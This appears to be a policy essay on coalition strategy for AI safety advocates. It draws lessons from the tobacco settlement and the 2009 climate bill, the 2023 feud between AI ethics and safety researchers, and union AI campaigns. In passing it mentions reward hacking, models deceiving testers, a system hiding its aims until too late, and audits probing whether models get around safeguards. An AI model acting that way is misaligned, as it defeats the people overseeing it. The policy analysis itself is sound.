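In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed the power to regulate cigarettes, while states were suing tobacco companies for the cost of treating sick smokers. On April 3, 1997, the heads of Philip Morris and RJ Reynolds met secretly with trial lawyers and state attorneys general at a hotel in Virginia. One health advocate, Matthew Myers of the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids, also attended.

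The states and the companies announced a deal that June. The industry would pay $368 billion, restrict its advertising and accept FDA regulation. In return it wanted legal protection, including an end to class actions, addiction claims and punitive damages for past conduct, although individuals could still sue. Congress had to pass a law for the deal to take effect.

Myers saw a rare chance to win reforms from companies that had fought them for decades. According to PBS, Stanton Glantz, a medical professor at the University of California, San Francisco, thought the industry would never keep a national bargain and preferred state and local action. In CorpWatch's *Dr. Stan Glantz on The Tobacco Settlement*, he pointed to Mississippi, which had settled its own case for about $3 billion without granting immunity or weakening the FDA. He calculated that a national deal at the same rate would be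 worth $3 trillion. That figure was inflated because he compared the whole country's medical costs from smoking with only Mississippi's Medicaid costs, but his point about immunity didn't depend on it.

The former surgeon general C. Everett Koop and the former FDA head David Kessler thought Congress could pass a good law, but kept pressing for higher taxes and tougher terms. Washington Monthly's *What Were They Smoking* (2001) describes a hostile argument in which protesters outside Myers's office handed out "wanted" posters accusing him of selling out public health.

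In 1998 Senator John McCain sponsored a bill based on the deal. As it moved through the Senate, changes that made it more acceptable to its critics in public health also raised its cost to the companies and reduced their legal protection. The companies gave up on broad immunity and asked instead for yearly caps on what they would pay in judgments and some limits on punitive damages. Eventually they decided the bill was worse than no bill and withdrew their support. In June, 57 senators voted to end debate, three short of the 60 needed.

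Michael Pertschuk, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission who trained activists, told this story in his book *Smoke in Their Eyes* (2001). According to Publishers Weekly, he concluded that the "killing blows" came from the movement's own leaders. He defended Myers, whom he knew well, and thought compromise took more courage than continuing to fight, but acknowledged that Myers had failed to keep important health advocates informed.

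In *Smoke in their eyes*, a review in the journal *Tobacco Control*, Shatenstein praised the book's inside account but thought it treated too lightly Myers's decision to attend the first secret meeting on his own authority. According to Multinational Monitor, colleagues had begged him to stay out of the talks. Advocates who felt betrayed were then hard to win back, and the movement split between two rival coalitions, ENACT and Save Lives, Not Tobacco. Shatenstein's objection is strong, because Myers needed those advocates to accept a deal they had no part in making. Pertschuk may still be right that their opposition was damaging. But a united movement would have saved the bill only if the companies had stayed in the deal and Congress had passed terms close to the original ones, and neither was certain.

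### What refusal cost and gained

In the Master Settlement Agreement of November 1998, 46 states settled for $206 billion, to be paid over 26 years, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007), but the FDA gained no authority over tobacco. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the agency that authority. States spent much of the settlement money on roads and budget gaps.

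Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in June 2009, twelve years after the original deal. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) notes that the law also required graphic warnings and let states and cities regulate tobacco advertising again. It left smokers' right to sue intact, so health advocates got federal regulation without giving the industry the legal protection it had wanted in exchange. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks still criticised the law as a compromise with the industry. Writing from the opposite political direction, Reason's *The Long Wait for FDA-Approved Cancer Sticks* called Philip Morris the law's main beneficiary, much as Yandle's account of bootleggers would suggest.

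*The "Global Settlement" with the Tobacco Industry* (Givel and Glantz, 2004) found that, apart from FDA regulation, advocates had won many of the policies in the 1997 deal within six years, and several that went further. Glantz had led the opposition to the deal, so he was judging his own decision. But smoking among high-school students fell from 36.4% in 1997 to 19.5% in 2009 and 15.7% in 2013, so most of the fall came before the FDA could act. The American Museum of Tort Law's *’98 Tobacco Settlement* quotes an anti-tobacco lawyer who credits the fall to the price rises that paid for the 1998 settlement.

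The delay may still have led to many deaths. *Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts* puts premature deaths from tobacco at 443,000 a year. If FDA regulation had prevented 1% of them, twelve years without it would have meant about 53,000 more deaths (443,000 × 0.01 × 12). The 1% is an illustration, and smoking kills slowly, so a law passed in 1998 would have prevented few deaths at first. The actual number depends on how the agency would have used its power and how much the companies' legal protection would have weakened later lawsuits.

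### The climate bill of 2009

The U.S. Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) was an alliance of more than two dozen large companies and several environmental groups, including the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council. It went public in January 2007 and asked for a cap-and-trade law, under which the government limits total carbon emissions, lowers the limit over time, and lets companies buy and sell permits to emit. Members paid $100,000 a year and bargained over the details, including which industries would get free permits. They hoped business support would bring in Republican senators.

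USCAP published its blueprint in January 2009, and Representatives Henry Waxman and Ed Markey built their bill on it. The bill would have cut emissions 17% below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83% by 2050, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Climate Change and Clean Energy*. The House passed it on June 26 by 219 to 212. ProPublica's *House Vote 477* shows 44 Democrats against and eight Republicans in favour, and the bill would have failed if those eight had voted no.

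Opponents then spent the summer attacking what they called "cap and tax", claiming it would cost a family up to $3,100 a year, and supporters of the new Tea Party movement confronted Democrats at town hall meetings. BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left USCAP in February 2010. ConocoPhillips (2010) said it wanted to focus on fair treatment for the transportation sector and on promoting natural gas. In July the Senate's Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up on the bill because no version was close to 60 votes.

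The political scientist Theda Skocpol argued in *Naming the Problem* (2013) that climate advocates had misread a Republican Party that was turning against any carbon limit, and that they had no organised public to push back. She also thought USCAP was lopsided. A company could shape the bill inside the alliance while its trade association lobbied against it, but the environmental groups had staked everything on a deal, so they kept making concessions.

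Skocpol compared the climate campaign with the one for President Obama's health care law, which passed in March 2010. Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions and community groups, spent $47 million over two years and organised in dozens of states. Each steering committee member had to assign two staff and agree on detailed goals. When the coalition lost its favourite demand, a public insurance plan, it kept pushing for the rest of the bill. Climate advocates also had money and field staff. One of their campaigns reportedly sent 200 organisers to 28 states and spent about $50 million on advertising. But it promoted slogans about jobs and pollution, and gave local groups no say over the bill. In a May 2009 Rasmussen poll, only 24% of people said they understood what "cap and trade" meant.

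Eric Pooley of the Environmental Defense Fund replied in Grist's *Why the climate bill failed* that USCAP was the most effective part of the campaign. He argued that it ended business's power to block climate laws and was the main reason the House passed the bill. The campaigners had also courted unions, faith groups and veterans, but those alliances were weak, which he blamed on execution rather than strategy. Pooley's employer was a leading member of USCAP and he was defending its record, though the narrow House vote gives his argument some support.

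Michael Grunwald objected in Time that Skocpol's report gave no evidence that the health coalition had changed a single vote in Congress. Skocpol herself wrote that Senate insiders dismissed the coalition's efforts. Grunwald thought the health law passed because backroom deals won over all 60 Democratic senators. The climate bill could not pass that way, because several Democrats from coal and oil states opposed it and Republicans opposed nearly everything Obama supported.

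Joe Romm, a climate writer at the Center for American Progress, blamed the 60-vote threshold and Obama's leadership for the climate bill's failure. He argued in Grist that Democrats should have used the budget procedure that needs only a simple majority. He cited Pooley's book, which describes how Reid raised the idea in March 2009 and two USCAP leaders argued against it. One of them, the head of Duke Energy, thought the 60-vote rule would ensure that the bill suited his company. Skocpol answered in Grist's *Learning from the cap-and-trade debate* that more than two dozen Democratic senators had voted that April to rule the procedure out. If so, the USCAP leaders' advice probably mattered less than Romm thought.

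Skocpol's comparison shows that opponents of the climate bill had an intense constituency and its supporters did not, but it doesn't show that a better-organised public would have produced 60 votes. In Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap-and-trade fight*, David Roberts agreed with her about the value of intense supporters but warned against hindsight. He wrote that without the filibuster or the recession, the bill would have passed and people would be praising USCAP's strategy.

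### Which features carry over to AI

Tobacco control advocates could point to people who had died, whereas freeze campaigners were trying to prevent a war that hadn't happened. They still drew nearly a million people to New York, so a movement can win mass support before the disaster it fears happens. But everyone knew that nuclear weapons worked, because they had already destroyed two cities. AI safety advocates can point to cyberattacks and to people harmed by chatbots, but experts still disagree about whether AI could escape human control.

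The demand to ban superintelligence until it is safe is about as short as the freeze demand, and could also go on a ballot. The ban is harder to define than the freeze because governments could count missiles but have no agreed test for superintelligence. Rules on audits and computing thresholds look more like cap and trade, which most voters didn't understand and opponents could easily rename.

Results are also harder to measure in AI safety. Tobacco and climate campaigners can use smoking rates and carbon emissions to check whether a compromise worked and to ask for more. An AI safety law might produce counts of audits or reported incidents, but those numbers could rise while the danger stayed the same.

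Offers of federal AI safety rules in exchange for preemption of state laws closely resemble the tobacco deal, which traded regulation for limits on lawsuits. An advocate who negotiates such a trade without consulting allies could face the same revolt that Myers faced. USCAP's lopsided bargaining could also recur, since an AI company can help write a safety bill while its trade association fights it.

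Time may be the biggest difference. Health advocates failed to win federal tobacco regulation in 1998 but won it in 2009, on better terms. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben argued in Grist's *Beyond baby steps* that global warming leaves too little time for such patience, and that after long delay a small carbon price would achieve much less than it once could have. Safety advocates who expect superintelligence within a few years have a stronger reason than Glantz did to accept an imperfect law now, but they also have more to lose if a weak law uses up their only chance.

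## AI ethics researchers and AI safety advocates

AI ethics and AI safety advocates both want outsiders to check what AI companies do, but they disagree about which dangers deserve attention, and they fell out publicly in 2023. Their disagreement is more basic than the one among tobacco control advocates, who agreed that cigarettes killed people but split over which terms to accept from the industry.

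### Two fields with different origins

Safety research grew out of arguments by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and by Eliezer Yudkowsky that people might be unable to control a superintelligent machine. According to Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned this worry into technical problems. One is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its assigned measure without doing what its designers wanted. The field also drew heavily on effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and on longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future is a moral priority.

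*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) traces AI ethics to older research on technology and society. The field gained momentum once companies and governments used AI in ways that visibly hurt people. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published a study of how accurately commercial software recognised the gender of people with lighter and darker skin. The field's two main conferences also began that year.

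If a bank's AI system refuses too many reliable borrowers from one neighbourhood, a safety researcher would probably ask whether the designers gave the system the wrong goal, or whether it fails on unfamiliar data. An ethics researcher would also ask who chose the goal, whether past discrimination shaped the data, and how a rejected borrower can appeal. Safety researchers mostly use mathematics, experiments on models and simulated attacks. Ethics researchers use statistics too, but also interviews, legal analysis and advice from the people affected.

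Philanthropists worried about catastrophe have paid for much of the safety research, and AI companies employ many safety researchers. Some leading ethics researchers left those companies on bad terms. Gebru joined Google in 2018 to change it from within, according to Communications of the ACM. She then co-wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a critique of the environmental costs and biases of large language models. Fortune (2023) reported that the paper contributed to Google's decision to fire her. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a non-profit meant to be free of the industry's influence.

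Ethics advocates' politics also tend to be more openly economic. In the AI Now Institute's *Trump’s Artificial Intelligence Action Plan Is Already Stirring Debate*, co-director Sarah Myers West blames the way companies introduce AI for lower wages and environmental damage, and wants the public to have a say in whether to use AI at all. Safety advocates have more often tried to persuade the companies' leaders.

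### The break of 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a Future of Life Institute open letter dated March 22, 2023, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. The letter warned of propaganda and lost jobs as well as "loss of control of our civilization". It asked for outside audits, liability for harm caused by AI, and watermarks to identify AI-made material. It cited the Stochastic Parrots paper among its evidence that AI posed profound risks. More than 31,000 people eventually signed.

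Gebru and her co-authors Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied on March 31. They agreed with several of the proposals and noted that they had suggested watermarking in 2021, as Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reports. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these ideas. They wanted regulators to deal with exploited workers, "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. They also rejected the idea that society must adapt to whatever the companies build, since the companies were racing by choice and for profit.

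Mitchell was blunter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose work the letter also cited, said that AI did not need human-level intelligence to worsen dangers such as climate change and nuclear war. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute answered that citing someone means claiming their support for one sentence, not for the whole letter. Academics ordinarily use citations this way, but in a political campaign a citation can easily look like an endorsement.

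Two months later, on May 30, the Center for AI Safety released its statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signers, alongside the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Bender, quoted in Goudarzi (2023), compared the signers to people who shout about a monster to distract everyone from what they are doing.

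In October the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice published a joint letter proposing three US policies to address both current and future harms. It was an early attempt to bring the two groups together, although Encode already worked on both kinds of harm and had not been part of their dispute.

### What ethics advocates object to

Researchers, donors, journalists and legislators have limited time and money. If they spend them on machines that may never exist, they have less left to help people whom a faulty system has wrongly refused a job or identified as criminal suspects. People with little power suffer many of these harms, and Roytburg and Miller call the result "deferred justice" because these people must wait until somebody has dealt with a hypothetical danger. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* extends the complaint to poorer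 countries. It argues that AI-driven misinformation had already done damage in places such as Kenya while people in rich countries debated extinction.

Critics also think that talk of extinction flatters the companies, because an executive who warns that a product could end civilisation is advertising how powerful it is. The warning also makes the machine seem responsible, when executives decide what to build, whose work to copy and when to release it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever Receding Horizon of the Future*, Burrell compares this to the Wizard of Oz telling visitors to ignore the man behind the curtain. Goudarzi asks why executives keep improving the technology if they believe their own warnings.

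The movement's money and ideas add to the suspicion. The Musk Foundation gave the Future of Life Institute about $4.2 million in 2021, according to PC Gamer, and was its largest listed donor. Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and left on poor terms, signed the pause letter. Sam Bankman-Fried also financed and promoted work on AI catastrophe before his downfall. The philosopher Émile Torres argued in Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* that longtermists helped cause the problem. In Torres's account, longtermists presented advanced AI as humanity's saviour, billionaires believed them and companies started building it, and then the longtermists panicked about the speed.

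### How safety advocates reply

Tegmark said that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously, and that Musk had no role in drafting the letter. In the press release for the extinction statement, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, listed misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks that also needed attention.

The charge of flattery fits the extinction statement better than the pause letter. The pause letter's signers wanted companies to stop their most valuable projects and pay for harm, so the letter is unlikely to have been meant as advertising. The executives who signed the extinction statement could look responsible without committing to anything specific. The donors' motives do not determine whether AI is dangerous, but they are a good reason to check which remedies a donor-funded group leaves out.

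Safety advocates, for their part, complain that many critics never engage with the argument for catastrophic risk. In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and dismissed stories about existential risk as fearmongering. *Big bang, low bar* responds to that editorial by arguing that the bigger the possible disaster, the lower the bar for taking it seriously. In one survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5%. Although that number is a guess about something without precedent, a 5% chance of collapse would be enough to close a bridge.

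Some of the disagreement is about how much warning there would be. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expects the dangers to arrive gradually enough for people to change course. Many safety advocates expect that a dangerous system could hide its aims until it was too late to stop. The two camps also disagreed about what the technology could do. Goudarzi wrote in 2023 that language models "aren't very good at innovating", a claim that is now badly out of date. Ethics researchers' concerns about labor, consent and power never depended on that judgement, and may become more serious as the systems improve.

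### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the displacement claim on the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some participants read five news headlines with opening lines about existential risks, immediate risks or the benefits of AI, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

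The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
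| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
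| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only the fall of 0.42 in Study 2 supports the displacement claim, and it disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test with a larger sample. If anything, the extinction headlines made people slightly more worried about immediate harm. Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing, and more likely to cause, immediate harm than existential harm.

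*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay from the safety side, goes too far in treating this as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". A participant can rate two dangers highly without giving anything up, whereas a foundation cannot spend the same dollar on both. The participants also read a handful of headlines only once, and the experiments included no funders, editors or legislators, whose attention matters most to the ethics side.

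AI safety probably competes with AI ethics less for donations than for legislators' time. A donor motivated by extinction risk might not otherwise have funded research on facial recognition, so safety grants may take little money from ethics researchers. But a legislative committee can hold only so many hearings and pass only so many bills. Britain's House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears about human survival must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it also said that nobody could rule out catastrophe. Comparing grants or committee agendas from before and after 2023 would be a better test of whether safety displaces ethics.

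There is also some evidence that messages about extinction are too weak to displace much concern about other harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns centred on extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation, and that public concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, safety advocates need to campaign on nearer harms more than ethics advocates need to campaign on extinction.

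### Separate literatures

Safety and ethics researchers also mostly write papers with others in their own camp. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. A chain of five co-authorships or fewer connected 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

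They also warn that the connection between the fields depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the camps. But the figure was 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of that concentration reflects how researchers collaborate in general. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% counted as "mixed" because their work matched keywords from both fields. Many researchers evidently touch on both subjects, even if few work closely with the other camp.

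*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines what AI ethics and AI safety researchers write about each other's fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, many of them from research labs. They used a language model to score how directly each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the concerns of both, and they checked 272 of the papers by hand. They then used the scores to sort 3,536 papers into four stances.

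| Stance | What researchers do | What they may gain | What they risk | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit the other field | Open debate about whose evidence and interests count | Personal attacks and caricature | 32 |
| Disengagement | Leave the other field's arguments alone | Time for their own work | Stereotypes that nobody corrects | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Share events or projects but keep separate agendas | A united front towards regulators | Neglect of problems that need both fields | 72 |
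| Critical bridging | Work on a shared problem and state where they disagree | Better methods, and rules that serve both | Weaker demands | 59 |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers, but that figure overstates the hostility between the fields, because a paper on, for example, how image classifiers cope with noise may have no reason to mention ethics. Open confrontation was rare, and more common in ethics papers (1.48%) than in safety papers (0.34%). Safety papers were more likely to bridge the fields (2.14% against 1.19%). Most of the arguing in 2023 took place in open letters, newspapers and social media, which the study did not cover.

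### Joining problems without merging communities

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour critical bridging, but want to start with shared research problems. They doubt that the two communities could or should merge. The fields have different priorities and funders, and separate groups can pursue ideas that a single community might drop. Some disagreements about values may also be permanent, and a forced consensus would hide them. Their approach requires less of people who distrust each other than Futerman's call for a shared fight against the companies.

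Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety both study how to explain a model's decisions, how to prevent misuse and whether standard tests measure what they are supposed to. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 safety papers and found that many dealt with practical faults in existing systems, such as errors caused by noisy data. They argued that defining safety by existential risk drives away people who would support the same protections for other reasons.

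Shared events have been less successful. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, mostly recruited through a 2026 conference meant to unite the fields. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines the least. One interviewee said that "the safety groups have money and presence", and another said that the attempts at bridging "didn't quite work this year". People who attend such a conference are probably more open to cooperation than their colleagues, so the gap between the fields as a whole may be larger.

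### One audit, two purposes

Independent audits are the demand both camps make most easily. If a company planned to sell a new frontier model to employers for screening job applications, a safety auditor would test the model before release, trying to make it write malicious software, deceive its testers or get around its safeguards. An ethics auditor would study the whole hiring process, including who gets an interview, whether applicants know that AI judged them, and how they can appeal.

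A model that selects 300 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 200 of 1,000 equally qualified applicants from another would fail the ethics audit, even if it never did anything dangerous. A model that selected 250 from each group could still help someone attack a power station. Fixing one problem can also worsen another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research in which methods for reducing toxic language made models more biased against marginalised groups.

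Ethics auditors and safety auditors both need access to the system, protection from retaliation and independence from the company. Neither group benefits if the company can choose to report only flattering test results. An alliance could draft legal requirements on these points together, and both sides would lose if legislators removed them. Ethics researchers have spent years developing ways to document data and detect bias, and safety researchers have experience with adversarial testing, so they could also help each other set the standard of evidence for audits.

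Ethics researchers and safety advocates would disagree about which systems to audit. A threshold based on computing power, like the one in California's vetoed SB 1047, would miss a small hiring program that discriminates, while a rule based on use in hiring, housing or policing would miss a dangerous model still inside a lab. Safety auditors may want to keep some results secret so that attackers cannot use them, while ethics advocates want affected people to see the findings. A failed safety audit might stop a model's release or further training, whereas a failed ethics audit might lead to compensation or a ban on one use.

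A bill could combine one rule on auditors' independence with two triggers for an audit, one for powerful models and one for sensitive uses. If its sponsors had to drop a trigger to win votes, safety advocates would want to keep the one for powerful models, and ethics researchers would want to keep the one for sensitive uses.

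## Labor unions

Many of the decisions an ethics audit would cover happen at work, where unions already bargain over pay, schedules and dismissals. Unions could bring members, lobbyists and political ties to a coalition with safety advocates. But most of the unions' demands concern how employers use AI, while safety advocates mainly want rules on how a few companies develop it.

### What unions want

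In October 2025 the AFL-CIO, whose member unions represent nearly 15 million people, launched a national agenda on AI, as Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* (2025) reported. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the federation calls on employers to negotiate with unions before they introduce AI and to give advance notice of job cuts. It wants workers who lose their jobs to get income support and retraining, and it wants workers to know what data their employer collects about them. It also wants a person to review automated decisions about hiring, pay, scheduling, discipline and dismissal, and workers to be able to appeal those decisions.

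Several of these demands respond to automated management, software that monitors, scores or disciplines workers. For example, a warehouse program might set the pace of work and warn anyone who falls behind. Under the AFL-CIO's principles, the union would negotiate over the program before the employer introduced it, and a worker who got a warning could ask a manager to overturn it. As with audits, a law on frontier models would not cover a program this simple, and a dangerous model still inside a lab would fall outside workplace rules.

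The AFL-CIO asks for a role only in government-funded AI research, mainly so that engineers build tools that suit their users. Frontier companies train their models largely with private money, so the request would not cover most of that training.

Individual unions have narrower demands. The Teamsters, who represent many truck drivers and warehouse workers, want a human operator in every heavy self-driving truck in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed bills that would have required this in 2023 and 2024.

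### Demands that serve both

Whistleblower protection is probably the easiest demand for unions and AI safety advocates to share. The AFL-CIO wants it for anyone who reports harm from AI or misuse of it. A nurse who reports that a hospital program misses signs of sepsis and an engineer who reports that a model deceived its testers both need protection from being fired. One law could cover both if it defined the danger broadly enough.

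The AFL-CIO wants companies to pay significant penalties when AI harms workers or the public. Unions would often aim these penalties at employers, while safety advocates would often aim them at developers. A joint bill would therefore have to specify who pays when an employer misuses a model that the developer tested badly.

The AFL-CIO asks that workers be free to override an AI system's decisions without retaliation, especially when lives are at stake. Safety advocates also want people to be able to override AI systems used in power grids and weapons. But a human reviewer who has to approve hundreds of recommendations a day is a weak safeguard, and an operator can't override a model that hides what it is doing.

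The AFL-CIO's agenda includes testing AI before and during use, but not a system for reporting AI incidents. Unions are familiar with such reporting from workplace safety law, which requires American employers to report a worker's death to the federal government within eight hours. California's SB 53, a law on frontier models signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents and protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks. A union could support extending this reporting requirement to injuries caused by AI at work.

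### The California campaign

Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed SB 7, a union bill on automated management. In February 2026 the AFL-CIO, its California federation and union leaders from several other states told him that his record on AI would affect their support if he ran for president. Nine union-backed AI bills reached him that year. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he signed seven and vetoed two.

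The best-known bill, SB 947, replaced SB 7. Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026) explains that employers may no longer rely solely on AI to fire or discipline someone. If they rely primarily on it, a person must check the decision against other evidence, such as a manager's evaluation. The worker must get written notice, a description of the data the system used, and the name of someone who can explain the decision.

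The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists the other bills that Newsom signed. One requires employers to give workers more information about layoffs caused by AI. Others ban AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms and the use of AI to infer workers' emotions. The Teamsters co-sponsored both bans and SB 947. In *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026), Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center said that employers' use of such tools had been "the wild west".

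Unions made concessions to achieve this success. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026), SB 947 lost its appeals process, its coverage of contractors, and workers' right to sue to make an employer comply. It's therefore hard to tell how much the threat over 2028 influenced Newsom and how much the weakened bill did.

The vetoes matter more to safety advocates. Newsom signed a bill that keeps licensed professionals in charge of clinical decisions, but vetoed one that would have protected health workers from retaliation for refusing to follow an AI recommendation. Nurses now have the final say by law, but without that protection if they overrule the AI. The other vetoed bill would have stopped employers from replacing mental health workers with AI.

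In the same session, Newsom signed two bills on monitoring AI models. The labor and safety bills moved in parallel, so neither group had to give up its own provisions to save the other's. That worked in a state where Democrats control the legislature, but Congress may pass only one AI bill.

### Strikes, votes and ties to both parties

Unions can strike, which gives them a form of pressure that safety advocates lack. In October 2024, tens of thousands of dockworkers closed ports on the East and Gulf coasts for three days in a dispute over pay and automation. Their next contract protected existing jobs and limited some kinds of automation. Hollywood's writers and actors also won limits on AI after strikes in 2023.

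Only about 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union, and very few of those members develop frontier models. A strike also works only while the employer needs the strikers. If AI could do most of their members' work, unions would lose much of their power, so they are more valuable allies now than they may be in a few years.

Most unions are closer to Democrats, but the Teamsters' president, Sean O'Brien, spoke at the Republican convention in 2024. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who has courted the Teamsters, co-sponsored a 2025 bill to make large companies report layoffs caused by AI. He has also co-sponsored a bill to test advanced models for dangers including loss of control. Senators like him could supply some of the Republican votes needed to end a filibuster of a bill that combined the two measures.

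So far unions have achieved much less in Washington than in California. In March 2026 President Trump proposed a framework under which Congress would overturn state AI rules and speed up permits for data centers. Union leaders criticised both ideas, and unions turned to contract negotiations instead (Bloomberg Government, *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails*, 2026). In April the AFL-CIO's president, Liz Shuler, said labor would make AI guardrails a key issue in the midterms (Ryan, *Labor To Make AI A Key Issue In Midterms, AFL-CIO Head Says*, 2026). Unions also rejected the Great American AI Act, a federal bill that would have limited state AI laws.

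### Where the alliance strains

The dockworkers' contract also illustrates the main risk for safety advocates, because it was a good result for the union but did nothing about catastrophic risk. Union leaders answer to members who pay dues for better wages and secure jobs. If an AI company offered job guarantees in exchange for the union dropping its support for a rule on model testing, many leaders would have good reason to accept.

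Some unions also work with AI companies. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers announced a National Academy for AI Instruction, with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, to train 400,000 teachers over five years. The union's president, Randi Weingarten, presented the academy as a way to give teachers a say in how schools use AI. The sum is modest for a union of about 1.8 million members, and the union still endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration eight months later. But the declaration asked little of its signatories. Supporting a bill to stop the academy's funders from training their next models would be harder, because the union might lose a programme that its members value.

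Unions' interests vary by trade. Nurses want the final say over treatment and truck drivers want to keep human drivers in trucks, while many electricians and other building workers want more data centers because building them provides work. A demand to slow the growth of computing power could therefore split the AFL-CIO.

Many safety advocates expect AI to replace most human labor eventually, and some look forward to it if people can keep the systems under control. In 2025 former researchers at Epoch AI, a research group that safety donors had helped to fund, started Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. The founders don't speak for safety advocates, some of whom criticised the project, but a union member could reasonably ask whether the movement is on workers' side. Safety advocates would be more credible with unions if they said what should happen to workers once safe AI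 can do their jobs.

The left is also divided over whether the danger is real. In Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), Leigh Phillips notes that many on the left share the ethics critics' suspicion of warnings about catastrophe. The socialist writer Richard Seymour called AI risk "100 percent bullshit". Phillips disagrees, and wants to confront AI companies through both organized labor and state regulation.

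### Do jobs move voters more than catastrophe?

Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Messages about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least. Pew Research also found that fear of job losses is the main reason Americans give for worrying about AI.

Other 2026 surveys show how much responses depend on the question asked. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll by the magazine *The Argument*. The table compares that poll with surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center and the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that published its results in *The AI Safety Majority*.

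| Survey | People asked | Question or statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | 3,008 registered voters, May and June | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% said it was likely |
| Jain | The same voters | Their two most important issues | 6% named AI |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | The employed people among 1,330 adults, February and March | Whether they worry about losing their job or working hours to AI | 41% were somewhat or very worried |
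| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, June | Congress should make sure someone deals with the risk of losing control of AI | 84% agreed |
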